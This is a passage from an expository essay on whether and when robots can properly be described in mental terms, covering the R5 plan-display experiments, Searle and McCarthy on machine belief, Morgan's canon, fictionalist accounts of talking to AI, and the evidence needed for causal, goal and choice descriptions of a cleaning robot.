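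The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The researchers showed the display on a large screen during some periods and turned it off during others.

| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of their account | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
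| Said they understood R5's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was large in both experiments and is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 in person). In Bristol, the visitors who saw the display were on average eight years younger than those who didn't, and more of them had science degrees. But the researchers had matched the groups for the video, and the gain was almost the same size there.

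Even with the display, people who watched the video got little more than half the available points. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report on the video experiment, quotes some mistaken accounts from people who had technical or scientific degrees and had seen the plan. One wondered whether R5 was making a three-dimensional map, and at one stage thought "it might be going to throw something into the bucket". There was a bucket in the pen, but R5 has no drive that concerns buckets and no means of throwing. Others thought R5 was looking for certain colours or aiming for a black spot in a picture. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from whatever is in view and what they already know about robots.

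People's confidence was also a poor guide to their understanding. Of those who saw only the video, 68% said they understood what R5 was trying to do, but their accounts earned less than a third of the points.

The names of the drives may explain much of the gain. Someone who sees "Detect Human" light up has almost been told the answer to the question about the robot's task. Like McDermott's "UNDERSTAND", the name shows what the engineers had in mind, which observers could have learned from a written notice instead. Repeating the experiment with the drives renamed "D1" to "D6" could show what the diagram itself contributes, because observers would have to work out what each drive was for by comparing the display with the robot's movements.

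### Did the plan make R5 seem to think?

In the video experiment, people who saw the plan used more mental terms, and the share who said that R5 was thinking rose from 36% to 65%. Wortham and colleagues had expected them to use fewer. They attribute the increase to people's surprise at how many steps are involved in moving around a room, which most people assume is easy. Seeing the plan made hardly any difference to how intelligent people thought R5 was.

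This result is weaker than the one about accuracy. The percentages represent 8 of 22 people and 15 of 23. The reported *p* value is 0.050, so if the display had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one experiment in twenty. If just one of the 15 had answered "no", the same test would have given about 0.10. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.08 for the actual answers. The researchers also compared the groups on several other questions, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

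The Bristol experiment was a partial repeat. There, 13 of the 28 people without the display and 15 of the 27 with it said that R5 was thinking. The difference is in the same direction but far too small to count as evidence by itself (*p* = 0.50). The combined totals for the two experiments are 21 out of 50 without the display and 30 out of 50 with it (*p* ≈ 0.07 on a standard test). An effect of that size would be interesting if real, but an experiment would need roughly 120 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

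The safest conclusion is that the display did not make people noticeably less inclined to say that R5 was thinking. This counts against the idea that people describe robots in mental terms only because they can't see the mechanism. The results don't show that understanding R5 better leads people to think it has thoughts, because Wortham and colleagues compared group averages. We can't tell from those whether the people who said it was thinking were the ones who had understood it.

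People may also have understood "thinking" differently. Someone who had just watched the six drives switching on and off might have said "yes" to mean only that a lot was going on inside R5 before it moved. More people could then have accepted the word without anyone attributing a belief or an intention to the robot.

### Four questions about a robot's mind

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often confuse three things. *Folk psychology* is what people ordinarily believe about minds, including the common belief that robots don't have them. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute someone's behaviour to particular mental states. The *intentional stance* is using such attributions to predict behaviour. A person could believe that robots have no minds and still take the intentional stance towards a robot vacuum cleaner.

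They also distinguish four questions for research:

| Question | In the case of the cleaner |
|---|---|
| Reality | Does the cleaner believe anything? |
| Belief | Does its owner think that it believes things? |
| Attribution | Which beliefs and wants does the owner mention when explaining what it does? |
| Usefulness | Does mentioning them help the owner to predict it? |

The questionnaires about Ellis and iCub address attribution. Wortham and colleagues asked their participants "Is the robot thinking?", which sounds more like the question about belief. Their accuracy score instead measures how much participants knew about R5's task and behaviour. No participant in these experiments had to predict what the robot would do next, so the results can't show whether the intentional stance is useful.

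People may attribute mental states to a robot without believing that it has them. Thellman and Ziemke cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but, when asked directly, denied that it had a mind. They compare this with watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. We say he is angry and wants it back, but we know he has no mental states.

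It is less clear what the viewer, or the cleaner's owner, does believe in such a case. An owner who says "it thinks the dock is in the kitchen" may mean it literally. An engineer might use the same words to mean only that the robot's stored map puts the dock in the kitchen, and a parent might say them as part of a game with a child. Someone else might have no opinion about whether the cleaner has thoughts but find the sentence useful for predicting where it will go. If attributing a belief to the cleaner means believing that the cleaner has it, only a speaker who means the sentence literally has attributed one, and the questions about belief and attribution are nearly the same. Datteri points out that the iCub questionnaire can't distinguish people who believe in the robot's mental states from people who merely find it useful to speak of them. It also can't identify people who avoid the mental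 description for fear that the experimenter will think them naive.

The mechanical descriptions sometimes include mental content too. In one story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. People can choose between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri observes that tracking a movement involves an internal representation that changes as the hand moves. Someone who picks the second description may therefore still be attributing a state with content to the robot, though a more modest one than understanding.

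### Testing what people expect

To measure usefulness, Thellman and Ziemke recommend the *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed to study how children understand other people. The experimenter shows a participant that somebody has missed a change, then asks what that person will do. The person's belief must be false, because if it were true, the participant could predict the behaviour from the facts alone. With the cleaner, we could move the dock to the bedroom while the robot was in the hall and ask a visitor where it would go when its battery ran low.

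The answer "to the kitchen" wouldn't show that a visitor had attributed a false belief to the cleaner, because a visitor who thinks it always turns left when its light comes on would give the same answer. The experimenters would need a second case in which the cleaner could detect the move, to see whether the visitor now expected it to go to the bedroom. Visitors would also have to know what the cleaner can sense. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with three robots, one that can detect things behind walls, one that can't see through glass, and one that sees roughly as people do. They suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and then adjust, which would make some robots much harder to predict than others.

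Datteri objects that the existing questionnaires cover only half of the intentional stance, because they ask whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them. An experiment with one-year-old babies suggests how to test for this expectation. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed one group of babies a ball that took a curved path round an obstacle to reach a certain point. A second group saw the ball take the same path with the obstacle behind it, out of the way. Then the experimenters removed the obstacle. The first group was more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, even though they had seen the curved path many times and had never seen the straight one. They apparently expected the ball to take the most efficient route to its goal.

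We could show adults a robot cleaner driving round a bin to reach its dock, then take the bin away and ask them to draw the route it will take next. People who draw a straight line expect the robot to choose a route that suits its goal, while those who draw the same curve expect it to repeat a routine, even if they also say that it wants to recharge.

### What follows when observers agree?

Thellman and colleagues measured how far the students agreed about which of Ellis's acts were intentional, using a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.99 for the woman and 0.97 for the robot, which they call excellent and take as a sign that people were confident in their interpretations. But these figures describe the average rating of more than 40 people, which is steady even if individuals differ widely. For a single person's ratings, a standard formula gives about 0.7 for the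 woman and 0.4 for the robot. For ratings of how far Ellis was in control, the single-person figures are about 0.4 and 0.15. Two students picked at random would therefore have agreed much less about the robot than about the woman.

Even if the participants had agreed more, we would have learned little about the robot. The students were judging posed photographs with captions. The stories about iCub were fictional too, and ten of them included digitally edited pictures. No program had decided to cheat at cards or burn a cake, so the participants could not have been detecting the reasons behind these acts. Any agreement came from a shared way of interpreting such scenes. Knowing this helps designers predict what users will say about their robots.

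Agreement among observers would be better evidence about a robot if it were based on correct predictions of what the robot would do in new situations. On Dennett's view, such agreement would help to show that the robot was an intentional system, but only because the predictions were correct. A single observer who made the same predictions would provide equally good evidence.

R5 had a program, so a marker could score observers' explanations of why its lights flashed as right or wrong. Of the 100 people in the two experiments, 51 said that R5 was thinking, but we can't tell from the list of six drives whether they were right unless we first decide what thinking requires.

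## When is it a mistake to describe a robot in mental terms?

Saying that R5 was thinking could have been a mistake in three ways. The statement might have been false. It might have been a guess that nothing in R5's behaviour or program supported, even if it happened to be true. Or it might have led people to trust the robot too much, even though it helped them predict what the robot would do. Critics of anthropomorphism, the description of non-human things in terms that properly apply to humans, make all three complaints. Each needs its own answer, because a description can be false without doing harm, or do harm even though it predicts well.

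### Is the lawn really thirsty?

John Searle gives the best-known argument that mental descriptions of machines are false. *Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov, 2019) explains his position with three of Searle's sentences about thirst. When someone who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty", the sentence literally reports a desire for water. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and Searle says the speaker's desire has it *intrinsically*. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived* from theirs. Someone who says "My lawn is thirsty" is using a metaphor for the lawn's capacity to absorb water. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality and doesn't think it is really intentionality.

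On this view, "the cleaner wants to recharge" is like the sentence about the lawn. Searle (1980) suggests in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we say such things because our tools are extensions of our purposes. For example, we say that an automatic door "knows when to open", although the purpose it serves is ours.

Searle thinks that running a program, however elaborate, is never enough by itself to give a machine understanding or attitudes such as beliefs. He imagines sitting in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to others. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. He has everything that a program could give a computer, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle then puts the room inside a robot. Unknown to him, some of the symbols now come from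 a camera, and some that he hands out make the robot's legs move. He doesn't see what the camera sees or intend any of the movements, and he concludes that the robot has no attitudes either. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines.

The obvious reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. The process might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, if it meets other conditions for understanding.

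McCarthy's reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument. Searle shows that a person can carry out a program without gaining the attitudes the program seems to express, but he doesn't rule out that something else has them. McCarthy doesn't show that anything has them either, since he leaves the "other conditions" open.

Searle also argues that without the distinction between real and as-if intentionality, we would reach the absurd conclusion that everything has a mind. Everything follows the laws of nature, he says, so everything behaves *as if* it were following rules and pursuing projects. Jafarov considers this unfair to Dennett, whose definition already excludes things like lecterns.

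Dennett has a different objection to the distinction. Biologists call genes "selfish" only as a metaphor, and they describe human beings as machines that natural selection built to preserve those genes. Dennett argues that if we are such machines, our own intentionality derives from the as-if intentionality of genes and is no more original than a robot's. Jafarov replies that this confuses two kinds of derivation. Evolution gave people the capacity to have beliefs, but people assign meanings to sentences and tasks to robots. This reply works for the label on a state in the cleaner's program, but less clearly for what a robot learns by itself, which nobody assigned.

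### What McCarthy's thermostat believes

A year before Searle's paper appeared, McCarthy (1979) wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is *legitimate* to say a machine believes or wants something if the words express the same information about the machine as they would about a person. He considered it *useful* to say so if it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

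A mental description can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He credits it with the goal that the room should be OK and with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. We can understand a thermostat without these beliefs, and McCarthy admits that he mentions them partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

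Searle objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs. If they do, he argued, the mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. McCarthy replied that he ascribed beliefs only to systems for which this is the best way to express what somebody knows about them, which excluded telephones and light switches. For instance, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand that the heating will go off.

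McCarthy and Searle are each partly right. The child learns from the remark about the candle that the thermostat has a state that normally occurs when the room is hot, that this state can be wrong, and that it controls the heating. Saying that a caretaker had been fooled would convey all this and more, including that the caretaker knows what a room is. McCarthy denies that the thermostat understands "too cold", so by his own standard "believes" is legitimate here for only part of what it usually conveys. Searle's objection is fair against anyone who claims the rest.

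McCarthy could be strict about which mental terms he applied to a machine. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he considered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. McCarthy was happy to say that the controller "tried" to shut it off and "couldn't", but he saw no reason to say it *knew* that it couldn't, because the system had no way to report the failure or allow for it. Similarly, if a bin blocks the three-state cleaner's dock, we could say that the cleaner is trying to dock and can't, but not that it knows it can't.

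McCarthy and Searle disagree most sharply about what to say once we have a robot's program. Searle thinks we would stop attributing attitudes to the robot if we could account for its behaviour without them. McCarthy gives several reasons to continue. We often can't observe what state a program is in, and simulating it might take a billion times too long. Attributing beliefs can also help us find faults. If a shared computer won't run somebody's job, a repairer can ask whether the computer believes the user has run out of time or has just had his turn, and can test each idea without knowing much about how the system works.

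These are good reasons for describing a robot in mental terms, but Searle could accept them all, since he thinks useful metaphors are harmless. They show that mental descriptions can still be useful when we know the program, but not that the descriptions are literally true.

McCarthy also thought we would seldom find two very different sets of beliefs that suited a machine equally well. A good set should be mostly consistent, include its own obvious consequences, change sensibly after new observations, and explain the machine's actions as ways of reaching its goals. He compared finding such a set to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless the message is very short. The theorems about artificial goals that fit any policy make this look optimistic, but the beliefs McCarthy would ascribe must also account for changes inside the machine, which a policy leaves out. The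 three-state cleaner is also so simple that, like a very short cryptogram, it may have more than one solution.

### Should we always prefer the lower explanation?

Even if some robots have wants, we need evidence that a particular robot has a particular want. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for similar questions about animals. Under this rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and improve with practice, so he didn't need to assume, as a visitor might have, that Tony understood latches.

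Under the canon, we should say that machine A "docks when the battery is low" and leave out what it wants. A good reason to be strict is that our impressions may be biased. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that people tend to see agents where there are none. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution would favour a tendency to make the first mistake. If Barrett is right, a strong feeling that the cleaner wants something is only weak evidence that it does.

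But Morgan's canon is hard to apply to robots, because it assumes a scale from lower faculties to higher ones. One cleaner searches its map for a route, and the other looks up its route in a stored list. Looking up a route seems lower than planning one, but the list is much longer than the search routine, so someone who preferred the simplest program would guess that a cleaner searches. McCarthy's rule doesn't need this scale. If two sets of beliefs explain a machine's outputs and internal changes equally well, and one set contains the other, we should choose the smaller. Under this rule, we attribute no beliefs to a stone, but we can attribute a map and a plan to a robot if we need them to explain what it does.

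Refusing to use mental terms can also be a mistake. Suppose the owner moves the dock to the bedroom, where the cleaner with the map can detect it. Someone who insists that the robot merely turns left when its light comes on will look for the robot in the kitchen. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like characteristics that animals really have. His point is strongest for apes, because they are so closely related to us that we have reason to expect similar minds. Searle likewise thinks it natural to credit dogs with attitudes, partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. A robot's ancestry gives us no such reason, so the evidence has to come from tests and the program.

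The same dispute has arisen over language models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) use "inflationists" for people who think at least some attributions of mentality to these models are warranted, and "deflationists" for people who are more sceptical. They examine the deflationists' arguments critically instead of treating scepticism as the safe default. They also point out that people often argue about a particular mental capacity, not about minds in general. Freire and colleagues likewise recommend separating what a system observably does from the capacities that might underlie it, and asking about each capacity separately.

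Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, also reject a ban on such terms. They think researchers have much to gain from combining work on minds with work on AI, even on complicated topics such as "theory of mind". Cognitive scientists already try to explain belief and motivation as forms of information processing, and AI researchers have begun to move from information processing to psychology. Shevlin and Halina ask only that people use the terms carefully and consistently when they compare artificial with biological intelligence.

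Suppose a cleaning robot records where each resident usually stands so it can keep out of the way. If the manufacturer calls this "theory of mind", buyers may expect the robot to cope with a resident who wrongly thinks the stairs are clear. A careful manufacturer would test whether the robot can do that before using the term, or just say that it predicts where people will be.

### Can a description that predicts well do harm?

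Suppose a robot cleaner comes to the door every evening at six and plays the words "I missed you". An owner who believes the robot missed him will predict its behaviour correctly. But the belief may also lead him to pay for repairs he can't afford and never ask where the robot sends its map of his flat.

In 2011 a group that included cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and computer scientist Joanna Bryson published the *Principles of Robotics* for the United Kingdom's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) quote the principle on deception. Under this principle, robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use them to exploit vulnerable users through deception. Instead, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Another principle classes robots as tools.

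Bryson had argued for a similar view in a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title "Robots Should Be Slaves". People own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots learn. So Bryson thinks describing robots as persons encourages bad decisions about who is responsible for what they do and how much time and money to spend on them. This objection applies even if the description predicts a robot's behaviour well.

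Wortham and colleagues add that a robot may be a tool for one person and something else for another. In a factory, the designer and the user both want the robot to finish its task. In a care home, a robot might be a companion for a patient and a tool for the nurse, because it covertly monitors the patient's health. A patient who thinks the robot visits because it likes them may correctly predict when it will come without realising that it is monitoring them for the nurse.

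Transparency may, however, make people value a robot's company less. Wortham and colleagues suggest that we value companions partly because they have interests of their own and still choose to spend time with us, which can't be true of a robot if it is obvious that its only purpose is to provide company. But they also note that a television can provide something like companionship, although everyone knows that it isn't an agent. Hiding how a robot works can cause problems too. In a 2006 study at an American hospital, nurses who couldn't tell what the robots were doing sometimes mistook correct behaviour for a fault.

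According to a pragmatic defence of the intentional stance, robots should be transparent, but describing them in mental terms is compatible with that. People who can't read a complicated social robot's program may have no better way to deal with it than to treat it *as if* it had intentions. On this view, designers may even encourage them to, provided that they tell people beforehand that the robot is a machine and make it easy to take a mechanical view when something goes wrong. The defence concerns only what helps the user, so it doesn't require the robot to have any attitudes. The results with R5 fit this view, since people who saw its plan understood the robot better but were no less inclined to say that it was thinking.

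Telling people that a robot is a machine may not be enough to make mental descriptions of it harmless. Freire and colleagues warn that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as though it had a human-like mind. Someone might know that a robot cleaner is a machine, for example, and still feel too guilty to switch it off. The researchers list 21 concerns about anthropomorphism in five groups, which range from mistaken beliefs and emotional effects to harm to institutions.

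The pragmatic defence also gives little reason to describe an ordinary vacuum cleaner in mental terms, because the cleaner hardly interacts with people. When it gets stuck, an owner who says "it's sulking" will take longer to find the rug tassel in its wheels.

### Depictions and make-believe

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people who describe a robot in mental terms are often not making claims about the robot. Veit and Browning, in *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, discuss a puzzle that Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer raised in 2022. People say that social robots are just mechanical artefacts, yet they are willing to interact with them as if they were real agents. Clark and Fischer answer that people treat the robot as an interactive *depiction* of an agent, just as someone can talk to a puppet while knowing that it is made of cloth.

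The idea that a robot depicts a character would explain why people don't seem troubled by the apparent contradiction between "he's sad" and "he needs a new battery". The first statement is about the character, and the second is about the machine. This idea explains less about a robot cleaner, which has no face and depicts nobody in particular. An owner who says "it wants to recharge" is usually trying to say where the machine itself is going.

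Veit and Browning think Dennett's stances can supply the missing explanation of why some people are more willing than others to interact with robots, why people can switch so quickly between treating a robot as an agent and as an artefact, and why they treat it as an agent only in some respects. We should expect all of this if people are choosing between two ways of predicting the robot. They would take the intentional stance when it suits their aims and the design stance when it doesn't, perhaps switching several times in one conversation.

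Veit and Browning present this as an addition to Clark and Fischer's account and accept that there is too little evidence to decide between current theories. Their suggestion also needs a way to predict which stance will suit a person's aims, because otherwise it could explain any choice after the fact.

In a related fictionalist proposal, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that dealing with an artificial agent involves an elaborate game of make-believe, in which we give the agent a life of its own. The game includes imagining what it does when we aren't looking. An owner on holiday who wonders whether their robot cleaner is lonely is playing this game and doesn't seriously think the robot could be lonely.

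Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within such a game, and that we can still use them to learn about the real world. He calls the game "prop-oriented", a term from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In Walton's example, we say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. We learn where Crotone is without believing that Italy is a boot. Similarly, a visitor could learn from "it's hungry, so it's gone home for dinner" that the cleaner has a low battery and is on its dock.

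If this is how people mean their remarks, they aren't asserting anything false about the robot's mind, and they don't need evidence that it has one. But fictionalism doesn't prevent harm. Vennells, summarising Roberts's 2026 paper "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" for the University of Exeter, explains that a chatbot's friendly manner can make people less cautious when discussing real subjects, such as politics or a moral dilemma. They may then accept false or biased statements because these seem to come from a trusted companion. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) likewise concludes that fictionalism offers insight into these interactions but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns, including emotional dependency and exploitation.

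Fictionalism also has limits as an account of what people mean. The viewers who said that Pepper knew a human was deceiving it apparently meant this literally. And an investigator who writes "the robot intended to go through the hall" in an accident report should not be pretending.

### One trip to the dock, in four strengths

A speaker who does mean to describe the robot can choose how much to claim. The four sentences below could all describe the same trip.

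| Sentence | What it adds | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "It moved to the dock." | Only the event | A trace of that evening |
| "It moved to the dock because its charge was low." | A cause | Runs in which only the charge is different, or an accurate diagram of the running program |
| "It went to the dock in order to recharge." | A goal | Tests in which the dock moves or stops working, with a check that the robot has detected the change; better still, a stored goal that guides the trip |
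| "It decided to recharge." | A choice | Evidence that the robot compared recharging with something else, and would have stayed if the comparison had gone the other way |

Only the first sentence is true of machine B, which docks after three rooms whatever its charge. The second is justified for machine A. The third is not justified for the cleaner that learned its route by Q-learning, because it turned left out of habit even when the dock wasn't working.

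The case for mental terms is stronger for the cleaner with a stack of stored goals, because the goal "recharge" guides its trip. This supports the third sentence, at least in McCarthy's sense. It doesn't support the fourth, because the programmer had already written the rule "if the charge becomes low, recharge". The robot selected a way to recharge but never compared recharging with carrying on cleaning.

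Now imagine a cleaning robot with 9% of its charge left. It estimates that finishing the hall would take 6% and the trip to the dock 4%. Both would take 10%, so it goes to the dock straight away. If the hall had needed only 4%, the total would have been 8%, and it would have finished the hall first. This robot has at least compared two options.

McCarthy suggests how to test whether the comparison mattered. He counts an action as free, relative to a theory of the agent's beliefs, if changing the belief "I should do this now" to "I shouldn't do this now" would have prevented the action. The test requires a theory that divides the agent's state into parts we can change independently. An engineer could overwrite the result of the cleaner's comparison, leave the charge and the map as they were, and see whether the robot stayed in the hall. This is straightforward if the program stores the result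 separately, but if a neural network controls the robot, the engineer may not know which numbers to change.

The engineer could then shut the kitchen door. McCarthy mentions that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted an intention to include a commitment to finding some way to achieve the goal. If the robot goes around through the study, it shows some of that commitment. If it stops at the door, "it decided to recharge" may still describe the comparison, but listeners would expect more persistence than the robot has.

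Searle would say that even this robot decides only in an as-if sense, since a program produces everything it does. The evidence would still be worth collecting, because we could use it to tell good metaphors from bad ones. Saying that machine B "wanted to recharge" is misleading even as a metaphor, since B would have left for the dock even if its battery had been full.
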